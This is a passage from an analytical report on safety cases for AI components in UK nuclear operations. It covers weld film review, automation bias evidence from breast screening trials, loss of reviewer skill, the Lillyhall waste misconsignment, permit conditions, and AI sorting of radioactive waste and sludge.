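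| Share of the other 9,900 films wrongly flagged | Films flagged in all | Share of flagged films with an actionable defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 189 | 48% |
| 5% | 585 | 15% |
| 20% | 2,070 | 4% |

At a false alarm rate of 1%, the radiographer would confirm about half of the flags. At 20%, 24 out of 25 flags would be wrong, and the radiographer might get used to dismissing them. These situations need different staffing and carry different risks, and the test set cannot show which to expect.

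### Why reading a sample stops few errors

In the same example, the software misses 10 actionable defects. If it raises no false alarms, it clears 9,910 films, including the 10 with missed defects. A radiographer who reads a random 5% of the cleared films, or about 500, will find an average of 0.5 missed defects. There is a 60% chance that the sample contains none.

Even if the radiographer never makes a mistake, checking the sample raises overall detection only from 90% to 90.5%. As a layer of protection, the check fails on 95% of demands, which is a risk reduction factor of about 1.05. To find nine of the ten missed defects, the radiographer would have to read about 90% of the cleared films, and the operator would lose most of the labour saving.

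Sampling is more useful for monitoring whether the software has got worse. For example, the operator could investigate whenever the 5% sample from 10,000 films contains two or more missed defects.

| Share of actionable defects the software finds | Defects missed | Average number in the sample | Chance of an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 80% | 20 | 1 | 26% |
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 72% |

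The operator would probably notice a collapse in performance, but would overlook a doubling of missed defects about three times out of four.

Confirming that the software still meets its target takes many more films. At 90% detection, about one cleared film in 1,000 has a missed defect. By the rule of three, the operator would need to find no defects in about 3,000 cleared films to show that the rate is no higher. Running known flawed films through the software at intervals requires far fewer, because 29 detections out of 29 support the same claim if those films resemble current production.

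People are also worse at finding things they rarely see. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Only 0.1% of the cleared films would contain a defect, a tenth of that rate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that professional training does not remove the effect in radiologists and airport security staff. If the radiographer missed 30% of the defects in the sample, the average number found would fall from 0.5 to 0.35.

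Planting films with known defects in the sample helps measure how often the radiographer misses a defect, but it may not keep the radiographer alert. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such "catch trials" did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

The radiographer's time may be better spent on doubtful films than on random ones. ONR notes that developers can trade missed defects against false alarms by changing the software's "operating point". Suppose a more cautious setting raises detection from 90 defects to 98, and false alarms from 5% to 20%. The radiographer then reads about 1,500 more films and can catch eight more defects, or about one for every 190 films, compared with about one for every 1,000 under random sampling. The developers would need films of sound welds to measure the real trade-off.

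### Evidence from breast screening

The strongest evidence that AI can replace some human reading comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each examination and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist.

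*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that the reading workload was 44% lower in the AI group. Radiologists in that group also found more cancers, but a higher detection rate does not show how many they missed. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

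| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its goal because the upper limit, an 18% increase, was below the 20% increase that Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept. It did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes increases. Sánchez adds that the trial tested one AI system in one national programme and did not measure deaths.

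MASAI supports using AI in place of a second reader for most examinations. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so it does not support leaving films unread after the AI clears them, as the weld application would.

A Spanish trial is closer to the weld proposal. According to its abstract, reproduced in cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic*, the trial applied two strategies in parallel to the mammograms of 31,301 women. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read the mammograms. In the other, mammograms that the AI classed as low risk counted as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reported that the AI strategy increased cancer detection by 15% and the number of women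 recalled for more tests by nearly 15%.

This is good evidence that a system can find more cancers even when people read only about a third of the images. The total could rise even if the AI wrongly cleared some cancers that radiologists would have found, provided that the AI strategy found a larger number of extra cancers among the remaining images. But the women in the trial also had the standard reading, so their safety did not depend on the AI alone. A dutyholder could copy this design by having radiographers keep reading every film during a trial period, without letting the software's results affect what happens to the welds.

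Nuclear operators also lack a natural equivalent of the interval cancer count. A missed cancer usually produces symptoms eventually, but a missed weld flaw may stay hidden for decades or first appear as a leak. An operator could instead look for missed flaws by inspecting a sample of cleared welds with ultrasound.

### Reviewers who follow the AI into error

People tend to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it (automation bias). CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that someone who sees an AI perform well may stop checking it and so no longer be an effective backup. In the weld application, the most dangerous case is when the software wrongly clears a film and the radiographer who looks at it agrees.

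Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment on this kind of error. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI's results and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so Sánchez treats the result as preliminary.

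Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, found a similar effect with chest X-rays. Radiologists read the same 90 images four times, once without AI and three times with made-up AI results. Four of the results wrongly described an image with lung cancer as normal. The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI, and between 20.7% and 33.0% with it. Bernstein and colleagues analysed only five radiologists, so each percentage comes from about 20 readings. They also cite an earlier mammography study in which 46% of readers found a cancer without computer assistance and 21% found it when the computer had missed it.

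The studies disagree about how much experience helps. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice was correct for the first ten, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false alarms had no effect on very experienced readers of brain scans, who rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable with or without them. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable without false alarms and 7 of 30 with them. That study tested false alarms rather than missed findings, and the groups were very small.

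Teaching people about AI may not be enough either. Sánchez reports on a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Physicians given advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those given advice without them. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the problem.

A reviewer in a plant would often check a finished result, as the second readers did in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026). Four radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 220 women after a first reading by either an AI or another radiologist. They found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed, or 38%, close to the 39% in the eye-tracking experiment. They also dismissed 13 of the 316 cancers that the first reader had found, and all 13 had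 been found by the AI. Overall, the review raised sensitivity only from 85.9% to 87.8%.

When the first reading was wrong, the second readers were about twice as likely to overturn it if it came from the AI, so they were not simply deferring to it. But the difference came mostly from rejecting false alarms, which does little to protect against missed cancers.

Reviewers can also lose much of the benefit of a good AI. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Their median score was 74% with ordinary resources and 76% when they could also use GPT-4, an older language model. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers did not test why the physicians gained so little.

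The table applies the eye-tracking results to the 10,000 weld films to give a rough idea of how the form of review matters. It assumes that radiographers would perform like the NHS readers, which nobody has tested.

| Review of the 9,910 cleared films | Missed defects found, out of 10 | Overall detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% |
| A 5% sample, with the AI's result visible | 0.2 | 90.2% |
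| Every film, with the AI's result visible | 3.9 | 93.9% |
| Every film, read before the AI's result appears | 7.1 | 97.1% |

Hiding the AI's result until the radiographer has finished nearly doubles the safety benefit of a full review and doesn't require better software. But someone has to read every film, so the operator saves little labour.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer also has to keep the skill to do the work. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of the films without an actionable defect, a radiographer who reviewed all the flagged films and 5% of the cleared ones would read about 1,050 films instead of 10,000. That practice would include few of the faint defects that the software tends to miss. ONR considers skill retention particularly important where people still make the final decision or have to step in when the AI is unavailable.

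The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find them. The study covered 19 experienced doctors and looked only at procedures done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

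The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a different mix of patients or a seasonal change might explain some of it. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts.

AI can be worth using even if its users lose some skill. In a randomised trial that Sánchez cites, AI assistance raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, a larger change than the drop in Poland. However, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on how much AI helps. For a safety case, the loss of skill matters most when the argument depends on the person's own judgement, as it does when a dutyholder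 counts a reviewer as a layer of protection.

A dutyholder can limit the loss of skill by having radiographers read some complete batches without AI and recording how many defects they find. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also suggest keeping a minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI assists. A certificate alone would not show a gradual decline, so the dutyholder would also need the results from the batches read without AI.

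### Existing inspection also misses flaws

Supporters of the weld application can reply that radiographers make mistakes too. In the 2023 pilot on structural integrity, human inspectors supported by modelling were finding about 90% of defects, which is also the target for the weld software. If radiographers also find about 90% of weld defects, they and the software would each miss about ten in 100.

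Breast cancer screening also shows that trained human reviewers miss many cases. The two radiologists in MASAI's standard arrangement together missed about 26% of cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives detection rates of about 70% for the German programme, which also uses two readers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the screening images of 119 women whose cancers appeared later, and the radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31% of them. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, on 115,973 NHS mammograms, Google's AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader.

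The reply is a fair argument about which arrangement is better. A dutyholder should not have to show that AI is perfect when the existing inspection is not, and comparing complete workflows, as MASAI did, is the right test. But this argument does not make a sample review a stronger layer. If the software replaces the radiographer and finds the same share of defects, the plant still has one effective inspection, so the safety case should count only one.

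People and software can have equal detection rates but pose different risks, because several radiographers will probably miss somewhat different defects, whereas one model may miss the same kind of flaw in every weld. The software's performance can also change when it moves to a new site. When the NHS researchers ran Google's AI at 12 live sites without letting it affect care, the incoming images differed enough from the earlier ones that the AI's threshold needed recalibration. The dutyholder therefore needs to test people and software on the same recent films and compare the types of defect they miss as well as the totals.

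### When to give a reviewer credit

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* distinguishes three levels of human oversight. With a human in command, the AI acts only on request. With a human in the loop, a person mediates all of the AI's decisions or the key ones. With a human on the loop, a person supervises and intervenes when necessary. Adelard considers a human in the loop the most realistic option for nuclear uses, but warns that it may not suit high-volume data processing, such as reading thousands of weld films. Under either of ONR's descriptions, the radiographer would be only on the loop for cleared films.

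A dutyholder who claims that a reviewer would stop the AI's errors first has to show that the reviewer sees the relevant output in time. ONR mentions that robots could eventually machine and weld during the inspection. If a robot adds the next layer of metal before the radiographer has read the film, the radiographer could still keep a defective weld out of service, but the weld may be much harder to repair.

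The reviewer also needs enough information to reach a different conclusion from the AI. A radiographer should see the original film, the acceptance criteria and the software's known weaknesses, as well as its verdict. Small changes to the display can affect how many errors reviewers catch. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers the AI had wrongly cleared when it drew boxes around suspicious areas on other images, compared with 33.0% when it did not. The researchers suggest that the boxes let radiologists pay more attention to images the AI had called normal, but the session with boxes always came last, so practice may have contributed. Sossavi and colleagues found that telling second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a person raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

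Adelard says people need to be able, in a sense, to do the task themselves, manually or with conventional tools. To be competent, they also need to know how to operate the AI and how it fails. For a weld reviewer, the dutyholder could require a current radiography qualification, regular practice without AI, and training on films the software has misread.

A competent reviewer achieves little without the authority to overrule the AI. ONR wants people and AI to have clearly defined roles and decision limits. The plant's procedures should let a radiographer hold a weld on their own judgement, and managers should not treat each disagreement as a delay that needs explaining. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, radiologists accepted 86.0% of the AI's false alarms when they believed that the AI's result would stay on the patient's record, and 80.5% when they believed that staff would delete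 it. The difference is small, but it suggests that people are less willing to disagree with an AI when its result is kept. A nuclear plant needs the AI's results to investigate errors, so it should not delete them. Managers could instead record the reasons for agreement as well as disagreement.

A person can carefully review only a limited number of films in a shift. The dutyholder should set a maximum number per shift and measure the reviewer's performance at that rate, with defects as rare as they are in production. A reviewer who does well on ten difficult films in a quiet room may do much worse on the three-hundredth film of a shift.

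The last condition is that the radiographer records an independent judgement before seeing the software's, and a third person resolves any disagreement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a precedent, the prospective study ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score could send an examination to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. The arrangement performed better than conventional reading. It also protects against a reviewer who dismisses correct findings, because one person cannot discard the AI's result alone.

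An operator that cannot have every film reviewed independently can reserve independent review for the welds whose failure would do the most harm. It could then claim credit for the reviewer only on those welds. ONR advises operators to begin with stricter controls where they are uncertain about the AI's reliability, so reviewing every film independently is a reasonable starting point, even if the operator hopes to relax this later.

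The credit given to a reviewer should be based on tests with films that the software has misread. Catching five out of five would show with 95% confidence that the reviewer catches at least half of the AI's misses. But a reviewer who catches 71% of misses would get all five less than one time in five, so such a short test would reject most reviewers who are useful. With 50 films and a pass mark of 32, the same reviewer would pass about nine times in ten, and passing would support the same claim. Collecting 50 misses in service would take 50,000 films, so most of the test films would have to come from the software's trials. Even a pass justifies a risk reduction factor of only 2, far below the factor of 10 that engineers may give an ordinary control system.

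## What changes when the harm is environmental?

When a pipe leaks, pressure falls or an instrument detects radioactivity, and people respond. A radioactive item in the wrong waste container may never produce such a signal. Waste managers call this error misconsignment, which means sending waste by a route not meant for it. It is the main risk in the sandbox application that sorts waste. In the sludge application, the risk is that an operator puts too much or too little in a storage container.

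Both applications depend on how the UK classifies waste. Low-level waste (LLW) can go to a specialist site, such as Drigg in Cumbria. Intermediate-level waste (ILW) is more radioactive, and operators have to store it until a deep underground repository is available. Some waste from a nuclear site is not radioactive and can go to an ordinary landfill.

### Harm that builds up unnoticed

A reactor protection system that has failed does no harm until a fault calls on it. A waste sorter faces a demand every time an item passes, and each item it misplaces stays misplaced. The total therefore depends on how long the problem lasts:

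misplaced items = items handled per year × share misplaced × years until someone notices

If an AI component misplaces 20 items a year, there will be 20 to recover if a check reveals the problem after one year, and 200 if the check reveals it only after ten. Halving the time to discovery reduces the harm as much as halving the error rate, and may be cheaper.

Recovery also gets harder with time. Workers can retrieve a bag from a landfill a week after it arrives, but perhaps not once it is buried under years of other waste. They also need to know which bag to look for, so a dutyholder using AI to sort waste should record the image, the AI's output, the model version and the container for every item. If a model later turns out to have a fault, the dutyholder can trace every item it sorted.

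Over-caution also has worse consequences than in many accident cases. Shutting down a reactor needlessly loses some electricity, but the plant can restart. LLW that goes into an ILW store takes up expensive space, possibly for decades. The National Audit Office's *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024) gives an estimate of 3.3 million cubic metres for Sellafield's existing radioactive waste and the waste that decommissioning will produce. If a cautious sorter put 1% of that volume in too high a category, 33,000 cubic metres would go into higher-grade storage than it needed.

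Sending ILW to landfill is still the worse error, because the operator may never find it, whereas LLW in an ILW store can be taken out later. The environmental case therefore needs a separate limit for each error.

### The Lillyhall bags

Sellafield Limited had a failure of this kind in 2010, without any AI. The company had set up a system to identify non-radioactive rubbish, such as mop heads and office equipment, so that it could go to landfill. According to the Court of Appeal in *R v Sellafield Limited* (2014), staff measured the surface of the waste with handheld monitors and recorded the results. Each bag then went through two machines in turn, either of which should have stopped a radioactive bag. Each machine had one detector head for dose rates up to 20 microsieverts an hour and another for rates up to 100.

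The high-range heads multiplied their readings by a factor in the software. The manufacturers had delivered them with this factor set to zero, and nobody at Sellafield corrected it. The system correctly failed mildly radioactive bags, such as one that gave off 10 microsieverts an hour, but it registered the most radioactive bags, such as one that gave off 30, as zero and passed them.

The second machine added no protection because it had the same fault, which makes this a common cause failure. The handheld readings could have been an independent layer, but nobody compared them with the machines' results.

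The system came into full operation in November 2009. It passed about 5,000 bags as non-radioactive, five of them wrongly. On 12 April 2010 the company sent the first 1,000 bags, including four of the five, to the Lillyhall landfill in Workington. It discovered the error by chance a week later, when staff put a bag giving off 41 microsieverts an hour through the machines in a training exercise. The machines passed it, but the operator also looked at the second machine's detailed report, which was available for every bag at the press of a button and showed the true dose rate.

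Those reports allowed Sellafield to identify the five bags and retrieve the four from the landfill. ONR's *Sellafield fined after incorrect disposal of radioactive waste* (2013) says monitoring found no contamination there. ONR's *Sellafield Limited pleads guilty to nuclear regulators charges* (2013) says the bags should have gone to Drigg, although the Court of Appeal later described one of the four as intermediate-level waste. According to expert evidence, anyone who had handled the bags would have been exposed to no more radiation than a passenger on a flight to Paris. If the fault had continued for years, people who regularly handled such bags would have had a very small but perceptible increase in their risk of dying from cancer.

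Carlisle Crown Court nevertheless fined the company £700,000 in June 2013, or £100,000 for each of seven offences, and ordered it to pay £72,635 in costs. The Court of Appeal upheld the fine. It accepted that there had been in effect no actual harm, but agreed with the trial judge that the company had been lax and to a degree complacent.

The case matters for AI because the system would have looked reliable until someone discovered the fault. Sellafield knew of no misconsignments from it, and 99.9% of the bags it passed were harmless. Random rechecks would probably not have helped much, because remeasuring a random 5% of the 5,000 bags with a working instrument would have had only about a 23% chance of including any of the five. Testing the system with a single bag above 20 microsieverts an hour would have revealed the fault before it entered service. An AI sorter needs the same kind of test,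 using known examples of the items that would do the most harm if it missed them.

### What the permit requires

The environmental argument has to satisfy the standard permit conditions for radioactive substances regulation (RSR), which the Environment Agency's *RSR permits for nuclear licensed sites* (2020) explains. Many of these conditions require the operator to use best available techniques (BAT). The agency's *Radioactive substances management generic developed principles* describes this in simpler terms as the operator doing its best to minimise waste, taking costs and benefits into account.

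The table lists the conditions most relevant to an AI sorter. They do not mention AI, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Condition | What the operator must do | What this could mean for an AI sorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.3 | Keep a waste management plan and a site-wide environmental safety case | Keep records that later staff can use to find what the AI sorted |
| 2.3.2(b) | Use BAT to minimise the volume of waste sent to other sites | Count over-cautious errors as well as dangerous ones |
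| 2.3.3(b) | Use BAT to characterise, sort and segregate solid waste | Compare the AI with manual sorting and with other instruments |
| 2.3.5 | Check at suitable intervals that equipment and procedures still work | Regularly run known items through the line |
| 2.3.6 | Set and meet criteria for accepting measuring systems into service | Fix the largest acceptable share of missed items before testing |
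| 3.1.1 | Dispose only of permitted types of waste, by permitted routes | Treat every misconsigned item as a likely breach |

Two of the offences at Sellafield concerned earlier versions of these duties. The company had failed to check that its disposal equipment was effective and to follow proper criteria for accepting monitoring equipment into service. The Environment Agency's explanation of condition 2.3.6 covers software used to assess waste for disposal, so the condition would probably apply to an AI component whose output helps decide where an item of waste goes.

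The Environment Agency says that staying within the permit's disposal limits is not enough if the operator could achieve lower disposals by using BAT. An operator using an AI sorter therefore also has to show why this way of sorting is better than the alternatives. According to ONR and the Environment Agency, participants in the 2023 pilot listed a study of options under BAT and ALARP as key evidence for using AI in a robotic glovebox. The participants expected the robot to reduce waste because nobody would need disposable protective clothing, but they also asked whether there would be a suitable disposal route for the robot.

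"Techniques" includes how people design, maintain and operate the equipment, and the Environment Agency extends the term to operators' competence and the control of contractors. The comparison therefore has to cover the whole sorting line. A more accurate model would not be BAT if the operator could not maintain it or tell when it had stopped working.

Condition 3.1.1 is stricter than a typical accident target. Under ALARP, a small remaining probability of failure can be acceptable. But if a case predicts ten misconsigned items a year, each one is likely to breach the permit, even if the resulting radiation dose would be tiny. The Lillyhall fine shows that a court may punish loss of control even when nobody has been harmed.

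The environmental case also has to last much longer than the AI. It must cover the site's unrestricted use after the operator has given up the permit. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), which owns Sellafield, does not expect all the buildings there to be gone until 2125. By then the developers will not be available to explain why their model put an item in a particular container.

For higher-activity waste, which includes ILW, the Environment Agency works mainly through separate documents called radioactive waste management cases, and it does not duplicate that work through the BAT conditions in the permit. Most of the argument for the sludge application would probably belong in one of these cases.

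### The Environment Agency's review

In 2023 the Environment Agency commissioned a review of whether its rules suited digital and robotic technology. According to the notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement site, the contract was worth about £66,000 and was meant to help the agency prepare to regulate such innovations while supporting their adoption. The agency awarded it to Jacobs UK, as recorded in the award letter for the *Digital and Robotic Innovation Review* (2023). In its *Digital and Robotic Innovation Survey*, the agency also asked people working in the field to describe their projects.

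According to ONR's summary, the resulting research paper, dated May 2024, found a growing number of digital and robotic innovations, including AI, relevant to nuclear regulation, and no significant issues with the permit conditions. It also found that the agency's regulatory principles were largely non-prescriptive and could generally accommodate such innovations, though some principles might need minor amendments for clarity.

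This means an operator probably does not have to wait for new permit conditions before proposing an AI sorter. The review assessed the rules rather than any particular system, so it provides no evidence that an AI sorter could meet them. Because the conditions are flexible, the operator also has to work out what "an appropriate frequency" of checks means for a trained model.

### Sorting waste by sight

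In the sorting application, an AI component would look for specific items of waste, which operators now do by eye. A conventional gamma detector would then verify the radioactivity of the items the AI identified. ONR says the existing process has no misconsignments because it combines careful human inspection with gamma checks. The aim is to sort faster while keeping that record, but the AI currently detects only about 80% of the items.

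Suppose the AI is looking for ILW items in a stream that is mostly LLW, and 1,000 ILW items pass through. At 80% detection, it picks out 800 of them and misses 200. The gamma detector then checks only the items the AI picked out. It can identify LLW picked out by mistake, which saves space in the ILW store, but it can't find the 200 missed items because they never reach it. If the rest of the stream goes to an LLW site without another check, all 200 are misconsigned.

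If the detector scanned every item and caught 95% of those the AI missed, only 10 would remain. The 95% has to hold for the items the AI misses, because even a camera and a gamma detector can miss the same item. For example, a thick piece of metal might hide an item from the camera and block its radiation. A gamma detector may also miss items that emit mainly alpha or beta radiation.

The result also depends on what the operator does when the AI and the detector disagree. The next table adds 9,000 LLW items to the stream. It assumes that the AI wrongly picks 5% of them and the detector wrongly flags 2%, that the detector catches 95% of ILW items, and that the errors are independent. Apart from the AI's 80%, these rates are illustrative.

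| An item goes to the ILW store if | ILW items misconsigned, out of 1,000 | LLW items sent to the ILW store, out of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI picks it | 200 | 450 |
| The AI picks it and the detector confirms it | 240 | 9 |
| The detector flags it, after scanning everything | 50 | 180 |
| Either the AI or the detector flags it | 10 | 621 |

Requiring the detector to confirm the AI's choice almost eliminates wasted storage space. It also increases misconsignment, because the detector wrongly releases 40 of the 800 ILW items that the AI had found. This arrangement is the closest to ONR's description. The detector's check is a layer of protection against over-caution, but not against misconsignment, which would do the most environmental harm.

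The table also makes the AI harder to justify. If the detector has to scan every item anyway, only 50 items are misconsigned without the AI. Adding the AI would prevent 40 of those misconsignments but send 441 more LLW items to the ILW store. Under BAT, the dutyholder would have to explain why that is worthwhile, or show that the AI speeds up the line in some other way. Scanning every item may be slow, which could be why the proposed design scans only the picked ones.

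An AI that detects 80% of ILW items would miss 200 in every 1,000. To misconsign no more than one in 1,000, the operator would need a second layer that caught at least 199 of those 200. Showing this with 95% confidence would take a test on 598 items that the AI had missed, in which the second layer caught every one. This test is more practical than the equivalent for welds, because the AI would produce that many misses from about 3,000 ILW items.

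#### Choosing which items to pick

The same equipment would be much safer if the AI picked LLW items out of waste that would otherwise go to the ILW store. An LLW item the AI missed would go to the more secure ILW store and only take up space there. The gamma detector would check every item before it left for the cheaper LLW route. If the AI wrongly picked 50 ILW items, a detector that caught 95% of them would let through two or three.

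| The AI picks out | If it misses an item | If it picks an item wrongly | The error that a check on picked items can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILW from a mostly LLW stream | ILW goes to an LLW site | LLW takes up ILW storage | Wasted storage |
| LLW from a mostly ILW stream | LLW takes up ILW storage | ILW goes to an LLW site | Misconsignment |

ONR refers to separating ILW items from LLW or non-radioactive waste, which suggests the arrangement in the first row. It does not say where an item goes by default, although the default may matter more for safety than several percentage points of accuracy. The mix of waste also limits the choice of default. If nearly all the waste is LLW, treating every item as ILW until the AI finds otherwise would fill the store with items the AI failed to recognise as LLW.

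#### What the description leaves open

ONR does not say what happens to the items that the AI leaves behind. They might go straight to disposal, through another measurement, or back to the operators who sort the waste now. In the example with 10,000 items, sending the rest back to the operators would leave them 8,750 to inspect, so the line would gain little speed. The 200 ILW items among them would make up about 2% of the items inspected instead of 10%, and people miss more targets when targets are rare.

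The meaning of "80%" is also unclear. If it is the share of the AI's picks that are correct, it does not show how many items the AI misses. If it is the share of images in which the AI recognises an item, the number missed depends on how often its errors repeat. With five images of each item, the AI would miss all five for fewer than one item in 1,000 if its errors were independent, but for 200 in 1,000 if it failed on the same items every time. The dutyholder needs results from the real line, counted per item rather than per image.

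The manual record needs similar care. ONR does not say how many items it covers or how anyone would have found a misconsignment. If it covered 500 items with no errors, we could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 0.6%. That figure also depends on how well errors were searched for, as the Lillyhall case showed. If independent measurements of already sorted waste confirm the record, the AI has a very high standard to match. If nobody has made such measurements, a fair comparison would start by making them for both methods.

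ONR quotes an NDA estimate, presented in March 2026, that autonomous sorting could save more than £400 million in storage and disposal costs, sort waste more accurately and keep people away from hazards. The estimate assumes that the NDA develops the technology and applies it to a wide range of mixed waste, which goes far beyond an AI component that recognises particular items. Whether such savings should count in the case is a separate question, but they depend on the sorter making few errors in either direction.

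### Judging sludge from falling drops

The sludge application has no gamma detector to back up the AI. A camera films drops of sludge as they fall, and the AI traces the outline of each drop. Established algorithms then use the change in shape to estimate the sludge's shear strength, a measure of how runny it is. The person who decides how far to fill the storage skip receives this estimate and a recommendation.

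The University of Leeds' *Easing the pressure on nuclear waste* suggests why the number matters. It describes work on a related waste, the sludge from Sellafield's Magnox Swarf Storage Silos, where the metal casings of old fuel corrode and produce hydrogen. Hydrogen that seeps out steadily can escape through the box's vents, but trapped hydrogen could come out suddenly during transport or a minor earth tremor and form a flammable mixture.

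Gas can escape from both very thin sludge, where bubbles rise easily, and very stiff sludge, which cracks, so the hazard does not simply increase with thickness. The main uncertainty was about sludge of intermediate thickness, where neither process works well. Using detailed X-ray scans, the researchers found that tiny bubbles there can join into networks that carry gas to the surface. If the skips in the AI application behave similarly, the dutyholder cannot make the AI safe just by biasing its estimate towards "thicker" or "thinner", because either bias could make a troublesome sludge look like a harmless one.

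The alternative is to put less sludge in every box. A Sellafield manager told the university that this would be the easiest solution but would probably need significantly more boxes. The project needs tens of thousands of boxes, each costing tens of thousands of pounds. For example, if the waste would fill 20,000 boxes at £40,000 each, filling each box to only 80% would take 5,000 more and cost another £200 million.

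That is within the £100 million to £500 million that ONR says the sludge application could save, citing the annual research review by Sellafield Ltd (2025). The similarity shows only that the claimed saving is a plausible size, since ONR does not say that the AI would be used on the same sludge or boxes. In its earlier funding proposal, ONR put the saving from better waste characterisation at several hundred million pounds, citing a conference paper on the sludge system by Lockwood and colleagues at Sellafield. Both estimates therefore come from Sellafield, which is developing the system.

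#### What a target of two in three means

The preliminary target is for the AI to characterise at least two out of every three drops correctly "when assessed in sets of three". One reading is that each drop has a two in three chance of being right. If the drops are independent and the operator goes with the majority, the chance that at least two of the three are right is:

3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) + (2/3)³ = 20/27, or about 74%

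Using three drops therefore raises accuracy from 67% to 74%, and the advice would still be wrong for about one in every four sets. Nine drops would raise accuracy to about 86%.

These gains disappear if the AI gets all the drops in a set right or wrong together. That could easily happen, because the three drops come from the same sludge, under the same light and in front of the same camera. The developers will probably train the AI on film of materials with known properties on a test rig, and if real sludge is darker or lumpier, the AI may misjudge every drop in the same way. The majority would then be right only 67% of the time, however many drops the operator used, and three matching answers would give false reassurance.

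Because the output is a number, the operator could also use the middle of the three estimates. If one drop is right, one is too high and one is too low, the middle value is correct. This raises accuracy to 85% if the drops are independent and their errors are equally likely to be high or low. If the errors all lean the same way, accuracy falls back to 74%, so the dutyholder should measure the direction of the errors as well as their number.

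The target can also mean that the AI must be right on at least two drops in every set. This is a far stronger requirement, because the majority would then always be right. Even to achieve this in 99% of sets, the AI would have to be right on about 94% of independent drops. Before it can design a test, the dutyholder has to decide which meaning applies and how close an estimate must be to count as correct.

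#### What the person can check

Unlike the radiographer in the weld application, the person who decides how far to fill the skip sees every recommendation. But they can catch an error only if they have something to compare the number with. Showing the AI's outline on top of the video would let them check whether it had traced the drop correctly, but would not reveal an error in getting from the drop's shape to its strength.

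To check the final number, the person would need other information, such as a direct measurement of a sample or results from earlier sludge in the same tank. The operator could require a direct measurement whenever the three estimates disagreed or an error would lead to a dangerous fill level. Some cases where the estimates agreed would also need a direct measurement, since the estimates can agree because they share an error. If no other measurement is practical, the person is mostly passing on the AI's advice, and the safety case should either treat the AI as making the decision or keep the fill level low enough to be safe for any credible sludge.

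## How should benefits be weighed against the risk that remains?

Limits, monitors and reviewers will not stop every error, so some risk remains however carefully a dutyholder designs the system around an AI component. The dutyholder must then show that using the AI is still better than the alternatives. This comparison is central when the case claims that the AI removes greater risks than it creates, but the ALARP test always requires it.

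### How ALARP decides between options

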